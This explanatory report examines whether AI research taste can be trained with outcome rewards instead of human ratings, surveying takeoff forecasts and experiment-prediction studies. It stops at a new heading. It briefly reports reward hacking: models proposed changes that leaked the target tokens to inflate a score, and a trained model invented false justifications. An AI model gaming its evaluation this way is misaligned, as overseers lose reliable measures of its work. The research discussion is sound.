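# Whether AI research taste can be trained without human judgment as the reward

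## What research taste is, and what could serve as its reward

Research taste is judgment about which problems to take up, which experiments to run and what to conclude from the results. Researchers recognise it in good colleagues but find it hard to write down. It has become a practical matter in artificial intelligence because AI systems can now do much of the rest of the work. They generate ideas, search earlier literature, run experiments and write papers, according to *IdeaTaste* (2026), a comparison of AI-written research proposals with papers that human researchers later published. How well these systems judge which research is worth doing is much less well understood.

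Developers improve such systems largely by rewarding good output, so training a model in taste requires a way to tell good research decisions from bad ones. Experienced researchers could judge those decisions, but their time is expensive, and they may have little to teach a system that has surpassed them. Whether another reward could work affects how fast AI could improve itself. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a quantitative forecast, predicts that better taste would be the main driver of any runaway acceleration.

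### The parts of research taste

An experiment in this field usually means training a model with some change to the process and checking whether the change helped. Second Thoughts' *When Decades Become Days* describes the work as hit-and-miss, and expensive enough that researchers are constantly limited in how many experiments they can run. They use taste to make good use of those experiments. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), a benchmark that compares AI systems with human experts, divides taste into picking problems, designing experiments and interpreting results.

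Research taste starts with choosing a problem. Suppose a laboratory has to decide whether to spend the next quarter improving its training data or building models that remember earlier conversations. The two projects have no common score, so someone has to judge which matters more and whether either is feasible.

Now suppose the laboratory has decided to improve its training recipe. Its staff have proposed ten changes, and the cluster of GPUs (the chips that do the training) is free for one week. Experiment design is deciding how to use that week. The staff could spend it on one change, or it may be better to try all ten on tiny models for a few hours each, at the risk that a gain at tiny scale vanishes at full scale. A sample task from Jaffe and Sherburn shows that good design can look undramatic. The researcher must choose 500 million tokens (word fragments) of training text from a pool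 of about five billion, taken from raw web pages in nine languages. Every language counts equally in the final score, even though the pool holds over a hundred times more Chinese than Zulu. The example run starts with a simple baseline to compare later experiments against. It gives each language an equal share, repeating the Zulu and Basque text to fill theirs, and uses no clever filtering.

The last part of research taste is interpreting results. If a change raises a model's accuracy from 61% to 62%, a researcher has to judge whether the change helped or the gain was luck. Training involves random choices, so the same code gives a slightly different score with a different random seed. In the transcripts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the strongest human participants measured this variation in their first experiment and then ignored any smaller gain from a single run. Anthropic's model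 Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a new seed.

Experimental taste is the part of research taste that applies once the problem is chosen, and it consists of designing experiments and interpreting their results. Writing and running the code is a separate skill, which Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) call experiment implementation in *Takeoff Forecast*, part of the AI 2027 scenario. They expect AI to master it sooner than experimental taste. *TasteVal* separates the two skills by having the tested model only describe experiments, which a fixed coding agent then carries out. This lets the benchmark express experimental taste as a compute multiplier. A researcher who reaches the expert's score with half the experiment compute has a multiplier of two. The benchmark does not measure problem selection.

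### How a reward trains a model

*Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) defines reinforcement learning as learning to achieve a goal by trial and error. A model makes many attempts, something gives each one a score, called the reward signal, and training adjusts the model so that high-scoring attempts become more likely.

One widely used method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), shows what the score has to do. The model makes several attempts at the same task, and each attempt *i* with reward $r_i$ receives an adjusted score

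$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

where the mean and the standard deviation run over the group. Say the model tries a mathematics problem eight times and gets it right twice, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right answer gets roughly +1.7 and each wrong one −0.6. Training pushes toward the former and away from the latter. If all eight attempts fail, there is no difference to learn from.

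Suppose the eight attempts are research ideas of equal merit, and their measured results differ slightly because of luck alone. Dividing by that small spread magnifies the differences, so training pushes toward the lucky ideas about as hard as it would toward good ones.

The reward can come from people or from a check. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's outputs, and a second model (the reward model) learns to predict their preferences. Its predictions then serve as the reward, so the developer doesn't have to ask a person about every attempt. With checkable (or "verifiable") rewards, a program compares an answer with a known solution or runs software against tests. Cunningham (2025) notes in *LLM verification* that mathematicians already check model-written proofs with Lean, a formal proof checker, and programmers check model-written code with unit tests.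 Such checks let models practice on a large scale. Silver and Sutton report that the mathematics system AlphaProof started from about a hundred thousand formal proofs by human mathematicians and produced a hundred million more by interacting with a proving system.

*Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, an essay by the AI researcher Jason Wei, gives five properties that make a task easy to train on: everyone agrees on what a good solution is, checking a solution takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the result tracks quality closely, and solutions fall on a scale from worse to better. Competition mathematics with an answer key has nearly all of them. Research directions do badly on most, because experts disagree about which are good, the verdict may take years, and each trial uses scarce compute. Some claims are easier to make than to check. Wei's example is a diet of bison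 and broccoli, which anyone can propose in a sentence but which would take years to test on a population.

The contrast is one of degree, though. Kokotajlo and Lifland also compare passing test cases with contributing to a field, but they point out that plenty of coding work has no clean check either, such as writing secure code that does what a scientist intended. People can also make a task easier to check by doing some work in advance. They can write an answer key for a mathematics problem or build a benchmark for a research problem, though a benchmark requires someone to decide beforehand what will count as progress.

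### Candidate rewards for taste

A reward for taste needs, in the words of *IdeaTaste*, "a reference for which choices are worth making." Four candidates recur in the literature.

| Candidate reward | Speed | Cost | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment results: run the idea and measure a score | Minutes to days on small models, weeks on large ones | Modest on small models, steep on large ones | Luck varies from run to run, and small-scale gains may not last at large scale |
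| Later capability gains: see whether finished models improve | Months or longer | A full training run | Many changes go in together, so credit is hard to assign |
| Live expert ratings: researchers score proposals | Minutes to hours for each proposal | Expert wages for every rating | Experts often disagree, and they rate before anyone has tried the idea |
| Stored human evaluations: citations, reviews, editorial decisions | Immediate to look up, but slow to accumulate | Very low for each example | Fashion and reputation affect them as well as merit |

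Experiment results and later capability gains are both outcome rewards, because they depend on what happened when somebody tried the idea. At small scale they are cheap to obtain. Jaffe and Sherburn price an hour on one high-end GPU at $2.50 and an hour of an expert's time at $119, so the 40 GPU hours they allow for a task cost less than one hour of the expert's time. Experiments on the largest models are far more expensive. Small experiments are also noisy. Jaffe and Sherburn repeated 24 experiments nine times each with new random seeds, and estimated that even a forecaster who knew every experiment's true average result would miss the measured score by at least a fifth of the usual change between successive experiments.

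Later capability gains are the reward closest to what a laboratory wants, but they are also the hardest to trace back to a decision. In the month of work that Kokotajlo and Lifland sketch, most of the computing power goes into one big training run while teams test ideas on small models, and the ideas that survive eventually go into the big run together. If the finished model is better, it is hard to tell whose idea deserves the reward. This credit assignment problem gets harder with every decision between the original choice and the final score.

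Expert ratings avoid the wait, but experts often disagree. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked AI safety researchers to score research proposals. For each research question, four researchers gave scores independently, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. Before discussion, researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better an estimated 53% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. Agreement reached 68% for revised preferences that a researcher held with strong confidence, and 77% on a final set of 92 pairs whose scores were at least two points apart on a five-point scale. Careful collection helps, but much of the gain comes from excluding comparisons on which researchers were unsure, and taste may matter most in those comparisons.

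Even if raters agreed, they could all be wrong. *rTaste* (2026) describes a case in which a language model's ideas had an advantage over human ideas on paper but lost that advantage once researchers carried the ideas out.

Stored evaluations are plentiful by comparison. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) built 720,341 pairs from 2.1 million papers, matching each pair by field and date and marking which paper had more citations. The matching removes some distortions, such as older papers having had more time to collect citations, but not the difference between what a field chose to cite and what would have been most worth doing.

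### Three meanings of "without human judgment"

The claim that AI can learn taste "without human judgment" can mean at least three things, and people who seem to disagree about it sometimes have different meanings in mind.

1. No live ratings: no person scores the model's outputs during training.
2. No stored verdicts: the training signal contains no judgments that people made earlier, such as citations or acceptance decisions.
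3. No human-chosen target: no person picked the problem or the metric.

By "human prejudgement", Silver and Sutton mainly mean the first of these, where an expert decides whether an action is good without seeing what it leads to. They worry that a system that learns from such ratings cannot discover a strategy that its raters undervalue. They do not object to people being part of the measurement. For example, someone who eats a cake and reports that it was good is describing a consequence, not giving an expert opinion of the recipe.

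The citation method of Tong and colleagues relies on human judgment through its training data. Its reward model learns from hundreds of thousands of comparisons between pairs of papers, based on their citations, and each citation reflects a researcher's decision that a paper was worth mentioning. The trained model then judges new research ideas without anyone having to read or rate them.

A purer case comes from Stanford. Si, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, built a system in which one model writes an idea in ordinary language, a coding model turns it into changes to a program, and a cluster of GPUs runs the result. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), which describes the same set-up, spells out the reward. On a task about teaching a small model mathematics, it is the trained model's accuracy on held-out problems. On a task about training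 a language model from scratch, it is one divided by the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts text. An idea whose code fails gets zero. Nobody rates the ideas, and no citation or review enters the reward. (The models had of course read a great deal of human research beforehand. If that counted as a stored verdict, every method that starts from a language model would fail, so the test is more useful when it covers the reward alone.)

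The method still fails the third test. Si and colleagues chose the two research problems, the starting code, the data, the metric and the time limit. They deliberately looked for problems with established baselines, where success would be easy to measure. During early development, models repeatedly proposed changes that gave the language model access to the words it was supposed to predict. This is proxy gaming, in which the score rises without any improvement in what it is meant to measure. The researchers noticed and used their judgment again, rewriting the evaluation so that the model had to predict one token at a time.

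Jaffe and Sherburn tested how much a ready-made target helps by withholding it. In "messy" versions of four tasks, the model was told that a hidden score existed but not how it would be computed. The compute multiplier of Anthropic's Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With four tasks the drop could be chance, but the models' behaviour is consistent with a real effect. In almost every run the models built a substitute test, and those built by Opus 4.5, an older model, often predicted the real score poorly.

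For experimental taste, a human-chosen target may be acceptable. The problem is fixed by definition, and a person who sets it once can let the model practise on it thousands of times. Problem selection is different because the choice of target is the decision that training is supposed to improve. A developer who gives the model a problem has already made that decision, and even an excellent result on that problem can't show whether another one would have been a better use of the year.

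## What takeoff forecasts assume about training research taste

Takeoff forecasts estimate how long AI would take to go from automating part of AI research to far exceeding human researchers. In the fastest forecasts, AI systems develop better research taste than any human within months of mastering coding. The forecasters have written far more about what such taste would make possible than about how to train it.

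### Why taste matters once AI does the coding

Kokotajlo and Lifland start their takeoff forecast from a superhuman coder, which completes coding tasks 30 times as fast as a company's best engineer. They guess that enough copies of it would make coding about a hundred times faster, but research as a whole only about five times faster. Researchers would still have to wait for experiments to run, discuss the results and decide what to try next. Much of the fivefold gain would come from using the chips better. For example, a laboratory could use its whole cluster for the most urgent project for a while, or end experiments early when they are failing.

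Once AI writes the code, compute for experiments becomes the scarce input. A laboratory with enough chips for 20 experiments a week could have 2,000 ready by Monday, but it could still run only 20 of them that week. What it learns depends on which 20 it picks and what it concludes from them.

In the AXRP interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland describes taste as a multiplier on experiment compute, so a laboratory with five times better taste learns five times as much from the same chips. He recalls that in his newer model, even unlimited coding labour, combined with today's taste, would make software progress only about 15 times faster. Taste has a limit too, but until AI reaches it, each improvement makes every experiment more valuable. He therefore thinks a very fast takeoff would come mostly from taste.

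Some critics object that the slowest step limits the whole process, so if half of researchers' time goes on something AI can't accelerate, research can at most double in speed. Kokotajlo and Lifland answer that the critics overlook the choice of experiments. An AI that picked experiments worth ten times as much would speed up progress tenfold, even if each one took as long as before.

The reply is sound, but the forecasters' evidence on how much taste varies is thin. They asked eight friends, all current or former OpenAI and Google DeepMind employees, how much faster research would go if everyone at the company were as good as its best employee rather than its median one. The median answer was 6.25 times overall and 3.25 times for taste alone. The second number matters a lot because the forecast applies it twice to get the tenfold difference between a superhuman AI researcher, which speeds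 up progress 25 times, and a "superintelligent" one, which speeds it up 250 times.

### From superhuman coder to superhuman researcher

A superhuman AI researcher needs the best human researcher's taste as well as their coding skill. Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that the first superhuman coder would have taste around the 25th percentile of the company's researchers. To estimate how long it would take to get from there to the best human's taste, they first suppose that humans close the gap without AI help or extra chips. They split the possibilities into four cases.

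| What it takes to close the gap | Probability | Time for humans alone (80% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, or almost nothing | 15% | None |
| New training environments that need no more compute than the coder's did | 25% | 2 years (1 to 4) |
| New training environments that need much more compute | 30% | About 5 years (2 to 15) |
| Solving a scientific problem | 30% | About 5 years (2 to 15) |

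The 15% is based partly on Moravec's paradox, the observation that skills people find hard can be easy for machines and vice versa. This makes it difficult to guess which skill AI will master last. Taste might also carry over from coding. Alternatively, great engineers and great scientists might share the same habits, such as noticing when they are stuck, and differ mainly in what they know.

The next two cases, worth 55% together, have engineers building training environments for taste. (An environment is a set of tasks plus some way to score attempts at them.) Kokotajlo and Lifland imagine an AI that manages a team of superhuman coders and practises on four kinds of task:

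- replicate a paper
- improve on the best existing result
- predict the result of an experiment before it runs
- predict the most promising breakthroughs of the past six months, using a model whose training data stops before then

The environments could become expensive if, say, large teams of agents had to work on big research projects that would take years of human time. A more basic difficulty, according to the paper, is finding ground truth, meaning a reliable right answer to score each attempt against. Without it, developers might struggle to build a suitable environment at all.

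How hard it is to train without human judgment as the reward depends on the task. A replication can be scored against the original paper's numbers, an improvement against a benchmark, and a prediction about an experiment against the experiment's result. Nobody has to rate the model's ideas, though a person still chooses the paper, benchmark or experiment. The breakthrough task is harder because someone has to decide which recent results were breakthroughs, and six months is a short time in which to tell. Unfortunately, it is also the only one of the four tasks that comes close to training problem selection.

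Kokotajlo and Lifland give two replies to their own worry. The first is that some research tasks do have ground truth. The second is that much coding work also lacks a clean test, so whatever trained the coder might train the researcher as well, "with a bit of extra tinkering". The second reply is plausible, but it assumes that developers had a method for teaching the untestable parts of coding. They may instead have rewarded only code that passed tests, and the model may have picked up the other skills without being rewarded for them. In that case, developers would have no method to extend to research and could only hope that the model would pick up taste in the same way.

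If the tinkering fails, the forecast moves to its last case, a scientific problem. Its examples of such a problem include a lack of ground truth and the possibility that research may require learning from much less data than coding does. The forecast's 30% for this case covers both, so the probability that a lack of ground truth is the scientific obstacle must be lower.

They expect a problem of this kind to take years but not decades, because the field has overcome similar ones. They cite progress in game-playing AI from AlphaGo, which beat the best human Go players, to EfficientZero, which learns from far less play. This is a good precedent for learning from less data but a weaker one for learning without a clear reward, since both systems played games with scores.

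The times in the table become much shorter once AI speeds up the work. Kokotajlo and Lifland assume a fivefold speed-up when the superhuman coder arrives, rising to 25-fold as it becomes a superhuman researcher. The median time for the whole step in their simulation is 0.3 years, or under four months. Four professional forecasters they consulted gave 0.55 years. At the speed-ups Kokotajlo and Lifland assume, five years of human work on a scientific problem would take about six months.

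The rise from 5 to 25 already assumes that taste improves along the way. If taste stayed the same while researchers looked for a way to train it, the five years would become one year instead of six months. That is still fast, but it assumes that faster coding speeds up the search. Faster coding would help much less if researchers mainly had to wait to see which lines of work turned out well.

### The argument that taste can rise far above the human range

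The later stages of the forecast require AI with better research taste than the best human. Kokotajlo and Lifland think that an AI at the limits of intelligence could be at least a thousand times better than top humans at choosing experiments. The forum comment *On the Possibility of a Tastularity*, a reply to the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, gives the fullest version of the reasoning.

The argument starts from differences between people. The very best researchers may have ten times the taste of someone at the 90th percentile of their profession, yet the two have similar brain sizes, nearly identical genes and, by ordinary measures, almost as much experience. If such small differences can have such a large effect, a human population trillions of times bigger should include people with ten times the taste of today's best and brains not very different from ours. AI developers can also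 explore far more than human evolution did. They could, for instance, build systems a thousand times larger than a brain or give them a thousand times more experience. Talent among existing researchers also doesn't cluster at the top, as it might if the best were near a limit.

In the "Tastularity" that might come next, AI researchers double their own taste, use the improvement to double it again in less time, and so on. The AI Futures Project calls this loop a taste-only singularity. According to the comment, an AI with enough taste would hardly need new experiments, because it could work out what it needed from the old ones.

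Kokotajlo and Lifland make a similar argument under their own names. They draw a loose analogy to Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something that has lasted for millennia will probably last for millennia more. They suggest that the best possible human researcher might exceed today's geniuses by about as much as those geniuses exceed their more ordinary peers, and that a thousand Earths might contain someone with ten times the taste of anyone alive. They call this highly speculative, and claim with confidence only that the ceiling on taste probably isn't exactly at the level of the best person so far.

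That last claim is hard to dispute, but the larger estimates are less certain because they treat differences in what researchers achieve as differences in taste. A researcher with a famous early result attracts better colleagues, more compute and more of the credit, so modest differences in taste could grow into very large differences in achievement. Still, it would be surprising if AI could not develop better taste than the best human researcher.

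Even if research taste can improve far beyond the human range, developers still need a way to improve it. Kokotajlo and Lifland remark that Magnus Carlsen, the former world chess champion, could study the game for billions of years without becoming as good as the top engines. Developers could build engines that good because every chess game ends in a win, a loss or a draw, but research decisions have no such result attached.

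The thousand Earths example has the same difficulty. Even if one of their trillions of inhabitants had ten times the taste of anyone alive today, somebody would still have to find that person, which would require a way to tell excellent research decisions from merely good ones. A developer training a model needs the same thing. The similarity between human brains may even make the developer's job harder, because if great researchers' taste doesn't come from bigger brains or longer experience, it is unclear where it does come from, and so what a developer should supply.

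In his reply to *On the Possibility of a Tastularity*, Greenblatt agrees that better taste could make algorithmic progress yield more than he had assumed, though he has no strong view on how much. He thinks training very good taste might be "somewhat tricky" but not that hard, and he suggests having AI systems practise predicting the results of experiments. The room for improvement in taste matters for takeoff only if some method of this kind works.

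### How the forecasters treat taste now

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project, where Kokotajlo and Lifland both work, released the AI Futures Model, which replaced the older forecast and doesn't use the four cases. Lifland told AXRP that the old method's biggest weakness was that it was hard even to formulate the question of how many years humans would need for each step.

In the new model, AI taste rises with effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for improvements in algorithms and data. The taste slope sets how fast it rises. Lifland told AXRP that the forecasters estimate this slope in two parts. They judge, mostly from surveys, how far apart the median and best researchers at AI companies are. Then they estimate how quickly AI will move through the human range in taste, based on how quickly it has done so in other skills. He said that both estimates remain very uncertain.

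This approach spares forecasters from guessing in advance which training method will work, but it no longer explicitly addresses what the reward would be. The older forecast included a case in which researchers lacked the right training signal and had to invent something new. The new model can represent scarce feedback only as a lower slope. The comparison with other skills may also make the slope too high, because forecasters can tell when AI overtook people at a skill only if somebody scored both, and skills that are easy to score tend to be easy to train.

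The new model made the forecasters less confident of a very fast takeoff. With Lifland's median settings when the model was released, better taste alone no longer made each doubling faster than the last.

A rival forecast from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, has no separate term for taste. *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) treats research as a collection of tasks. The share that AI can automate rises along an S-shaped curve as effective compute grows, and humans do the rest. Choosing a research direction would be one of those tasks, presumably one automated late. The two models differ in structure, but in both, AI acquires taste as a result of general progress.

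When the AI Futures Model came out, Kokotajlo thought it plausible that much larger versions of current systems, trained on far more varied and much longer tasks, could automate all or almost all of AI research. He also guessed that taste would be improving significantly by the time AI agents made coding ten times faster. His brief account does not specify what the longer tasks would reward.

Progress in coding continued to drive the forecasts in early 2026. In April, Kokotajlo (2026) reported that his median date for fully automated coding had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. His reasons included faster growth in the length of coding tasks that AI could complete and the commercial success of coding agents. None was specifically about research taste, but their medians for an AI that matches top experts at virtually every cognitive task, which would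 include taste, also moved about a year and a half earlier.

Part of the explanation is that forecasters had little evidence on taste. In a comment on the AI Futures Project blog, Lifland called the taste slope "by far the most important parameter for takeoff" and said it was the main reason he and Kokotajlo disagree about takeoff speed. But he said on the AXRP podcast that the rate at which AI improves at taste "essentially hasn't been studied at all, publicly at least".

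Later in 2026, the AI Futures Project revised its numbers in response to evidence about taste from a forthcoming evaluation by P-Zero Research. Lifland raised his median slope from 2.1 to 2.3. The evaluation also influenced another forecaster, Brendan Halstead, who chose 2.69, while Kokotajlo kept his value of 3. A separate change to the model made very fast takeoffs less likely by accounting for the training a laboratory has to do before it can benefit from a software improvement.

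According to Halstead, preliminary results put Anthropic's Opus 5 level with "expert humans" in research taste on P-Zero's verifiable tasks. This supports the view that taste can reach expert level as models improve, but these tasks come with a way to check success, which seemed to help Opus 5.0 in Jaffe and Sherburn's tests. The forecasters therefore have some direct evidence for their slope for experimental taste, but still have to rely on the comparison with other skills for problem selection.

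## The case for experiment results: training models to predict which idea works

Much of experimental taste is the ability to forecast results. A researcher who can predict that a change won't help doesn't have to use compute to find out, which is also why Jaffe and Sherburn test how well models predict results. In his reply to *On the Possibility of a Tastularity*, Greenblatt suggests that AI systems practise such predictions. They would train on the results of tens of thousands of experiments, and their predictions would then help determine which new ones to run.

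No human could study that many experiments and guess each result before seeing it, but a model can do this through ordinary training. The results provide what Greenblatt calls "relatively clean outcomes based feedback for AIs".

The second half of the proposal is to choose experiments by their value of information, meaning how much the result would improve the decision it informs. Suppose a change to a training recipe would save a laboratory $1 million if it works and waste $1 million if it doesn't. If the model predicts a 95% chance that it works, the laboratory can adopt it untested and gain $900,000 on average. A perfectly reliable test would raise the average to $950,000, so the test is worth $50,000. At a 50% chance, adopting the change untested gains nothing on average, while testing it first gains $500,000. If the test costs $100,000, it is worth running only in the second case. The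 model therefore has to assign accurate probabilities as well as usually pick the winner.

### Training on published results

*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) describes a five-step version of the first half that uses published papers.

1. Collect pairs of ideas with known results. Wen and colleagues took papers from major AI conferences and paired up methods that the same paper had compared, such as two ways of getting a chatbot to ignore its safety training. The winner was the method that did better on most of the benchmarks, with at least three benchmarks per pair.
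2. Hide the results. A language model summarised each idea from the original paper, with instructions to leave out how well it had worked.
3. Train a model to pick the winner. They used 6,000 pairs to train GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model.
4. Test it on later ideas. Each of the 1,585 test pairs included at least one idea published after GPT-4.1's original training data ended.
5. Use the trained model to rank new proposals.

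Training clearly helped a great deal. The trained model, which could also search earlier papers, picked the winner in 77% of the test pairs. GPT-4.1 without the training scored about 52%, and other leading models of the time did little better. Wen and colleagues describe that as random guessing, which is slightly harsh because they showed the model every pair in both orders and counted an answer as right only if it picked the winner both times. A model that guessed independently each time would score 25%.

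Wen and colleagues also recruited 25 researchers to make the same predictions for 45 pairs about language models, which they describe as a challenging subset. Five researchers with relevant backgrounds judged each pair, each spending about nine minutes on it. Their majority vote was right 48.9% of the time, compared with 64.4% for the trained model. Even when Wen and colleagues counted only the best researcher on each topic, chosen after the fact, human accuracy was 60%.

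If experts can't tell which of two ideas will work better, their ratings would be a poor reward for this skill, and measured results could teach a model something its raters don't know. But the comparison is small, and the model beat the majority vote by only seven pairs. The experts also spent only nine minutes with a summary, while researchers choosing their own experiments usually know the code, the data and what has failed recently.

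A much smaller model can learn the task too. Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, built 11,488 pairs from public leaderboards, which list different methods' scores on a benchmark. They trained a model with eight billion parameters (its adjustable numbers), and it picked the winner 77.1% of the time under the same two-order rule. OpenAI's far larger GPT-5, with no special training, scored 61.1%.

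Mule and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, with a reward of +3 for picking the winner and −3 for picking the loser, plus a small amount for correct formatting. Accuracy reached around 71% to 73%, but the explanations were often poor. One version of the model stopped giving reasons, and when the researchers penalised short responses, it repeated the same few sentences before answering. Another version justified its choices by calling an idea "more recent" when the descriptions contained no dates. Rewarding correct predictions evidently doesn't guarantee that a model can explain them.

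### What a forecast is worth

Even a forecaster that is right only three times in four can help a laboratory a lot, because laboratories can usually think of many more ideas than they can test.

Suppose the true values of a batch of ideas follow a bell curve, and the model's predictions correlate with them at *r*, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means perfect prediction. If the laboratory runs only the idea that the model ranks first out of *n*, the expected value of that idea, in standard deviations above the average idea, is

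$$E[\text{value of top pick}] = r \times m_n$$

where $m_n$ is the expected value of the best of *n* random ideas. For ten ideas $m_{10}$ is about 1.54, so a model with *r* = 0.6 finds an idea about 0.92 standard deviations above average. Without a model, the laboratory would have to run three or four random ideas and keep the best one to do as well ($m_3$ is 0.85 and $m_4$ is 1.03). The same assumptions also give the chance of picking the better of two random ideas, which is $\tfrac{1}{2} + \arcsin(r)/\pi$.

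| Correlation *r* | Picks the better of two ideas | Value of top pick out of ten | Random ideas to run for the same value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 60% | 0.46 | Between 1 and 2 |
| 0.6 | 70% | 0.92 | Between 3 and 4 |
| 0.7 | 75% | 1.08 | Between 4 and 5 |
| 0.8 | 80% | 1.23 | Between 5 and 6 |
| 1.0 | 100% | 1.54 | 10 |

Having more ideas to choose from also helps. With *r* still at 0.6, the top pick out of a hundred is on average about 1.5 standard deviations above the average idea, nearly as good as the best of ten random ideas after running them all. But it takes many more ideas to make up for a less accurate judge. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2026) calculates under a similar model that a judge who picks the better of two programs 61.5% of the time would need 907 candidates to match a judge with 79.4% accuracy who sees only eight.

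Current models do fairly well on this scale even without special training. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) had three AI models write and carry out 288 ideas for changing the programs that solve eight small machine learning tasks. Five models then predicted the score each change would produce. The best of them, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, had an $R^2$ of 0.49, meaning its predictions and the actual score changes correlated at about 0.7. It correctly predicted whether the score would rise or fall for 82% of the ideas. The weakest, Kimi K3, had an $R^2$ of 0.13.

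Bansal and colleagues conclude that every model underestimated how much ideas would change the score. When an idea improved the score by two standard deviations, Opus 5.5 predicted an improvement of about 1.2. But a forecaster who can foresee only part of the outcome should predict smaller changes than those that occur. With an $R^2$ of 0.49, the best possible predictions would have averaged about 1.0 for such an idea, so Opus 5.5's were, if anything, slightly too large. The unevenness of its accuracy is a greater concern. Opus 5.5 had an $R^2$ of 0.94 for classifying toxic comments and 0.39 for identifying dog breeds, so a laboratory starting on a new kind of problem wouldn't know how accurate the predictions would be.

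The bell curve may also make the method look better than it is, because most of the 288 ideas had only a modest effect. If a few unusual ideas account for most of a field's progress, a forecaster's value depends on recognising them, and they may be the ideas least like its training data. Its predictions could correlate well with results overall even if it missed those ideas.

### Forecasts inside a research agent

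A more demanding test is whether forecasts help an AI system reach better results with the same compute. Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026) ran this test in *AI Research Preference Models*, using an agent that has 24 hours on one GPU to write a program for a machine learning task. Normally the agent writes one modification of its best program so far and runs it. In their version, the agent wrote 15 modifications, and a language model that could see the scores of earlier programs compared them two at a time in a knockout tournament. The agent then ran only the winner.

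Over 20 tasks with ten runs each, the average score rose from 0.684 to 0.711, on a scale where 1 matches the best published result. A second version ran brief pilot experiments, typically on less data or for less training time, before choosing. The pilots took compute away from the main search and slowed its early progress, but this version finished at 0.729. The first version reached the ordinary agent's 24-hour score in 14.9 hours, and the second in 15.5.

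These savings are useful but not dramatic. Foster and colleagues estimate that a run with either kind of help had about a 59% chance of beating an ordinary run on a randomly chosen task, and the lower end of the confidence interval was barely above 50%. But they used an off-the-shelf language model that had not been trained on experiment results, so their experiment is little evidence of how far Greenblatt's method could go.

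Lee and colleagues did train their model on results, using 5,000 program pairs from the collection assembled for *Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). The best untrained model was right 61.5% of the time on that collection. After training, Lee and colleagues' nine-billion-parameter model picked the better program in 79.4% of held-out pairs, up from 54.5%. The training took about four hours on eight GPUs.

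Training also made the model better calibrated, which it needs to be to choose experiments by their value of information. Before training, its average confidence was 89%, but it was right only slightly more than half the time. Afterwards, it was at least 90% confident on 38% of the pairs of ideas, and it was right on 95% of those. A laboratory could reasonably skip the experiments in that group and use its compute on the others.

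Lee and colleagues then put the trained model into three research agents. In two of them, it replaced every test run during the search, so the agent ran only its final program. Those two finished 4.4 and 7.5 times faster, with average scores within 0.01 of the originals. The third agent, which already used a language model to choose among programs, became faster and scored higher. With a model that was right only 56% of the time, all three agents scored lower than their original versions. Each figure comes from a single run on each of ten tasks, so the exact numbers mean little, but it makes sense that a poor forecaster could be worse than none, because an agent that treats a wrong forecast as a measurement will build on the wrong program.

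### Whether published results are a fair sample

One objection to learning from papers is that researchers mostly publish what worked. A new method is usually published because it beat the older methods in the same paper, so a model could score well by learning to pick whatever sounds new. Such a model would be of little use to a lab, where all the ideas are new and most fail.

Wen and colleagues checked for this. Their model did about equally well whether the newer or the older idea had won, and adding the name of a famous laboratory to the losing idea didn't mislead it. They also had a language model suggest hundreds of other shortcuts. For 255 of the 289 they could test, their own model remained reasonably accurate on pairs where the shortcut pointed to the wrong answer. Its predictions did somewhat favour more complex and specialised ideas.

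These checks make a simple shortcut unlikely, but they don't show how well the model judges unpublished ideas. Wen and colleagues tested that on 33 comparisons from an earlier study, in which researchers had spent an average of 103 hours carrying out each unpublished idea. The model was right on 21, or 63.6%, well below its 77% on published ideas. Random guessing would do at least that well about one time in twelve. The model may well have some skill on unpublished ideas, but this test is too small to establish it.

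Training on published papers also reintroduces human judgment. The label on each pair comes from an experiment, but conference reviewers helped decide which experiments are in the collection by judging which papers were worth publishing.

Laboratories can avoid this problem by keeping records of everything they run, failures included. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, did so on a fairly large scale and came closer than anyone else here to testing what Greenblatt proposed. They collected 2,653 experiments on training and running language models, which took 171,862 GPU-hours. They then gave Claude Opus 5 some of the records and asked it to predict the results of other experiments. In the five settings they tested this way, the rank correlation between predicted and actual results rose from 0.51 without the records to 0.77 with them. (Rank correlation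 measures how well two orderings agree.)

Records from one kind of model even helped with others. Opus 5's average correlation on a pretraining set-up rose from 0.63 to 0.73 when it had records only from four other set-ups. In one of the settings, Wang and colleagues compared 13 language models with and without the records, and the weakest model with them did slightly better than the strongest without them. Past results therefore seem to provide information that a generally capable model doesn't have.

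The model needs some understanding to use such records well. In one case, a simple statistical method predicted that a variant of Muon, a training algorithm, would help a model called Nanochat, because other variants had mostly helped elsewhere. But Nanochat already used Muon, and the change made it worse. Opus 5 predicted the loss almost exactly without seeing any records.

Wang and colleagues put the records in the model's prompt rather than training it on them, so Greenblatt's full proposal remains untested. A large laboratory could afford to test it. Their experiments averaged about 65 GPU-hours each, so 30,000 similar ones would take roughly two million GPU-hours, or about $5 million at the price Jaffe and Sherburn use. But most of the experiments trained models with fewer than 200 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

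### Whether the answers leaked

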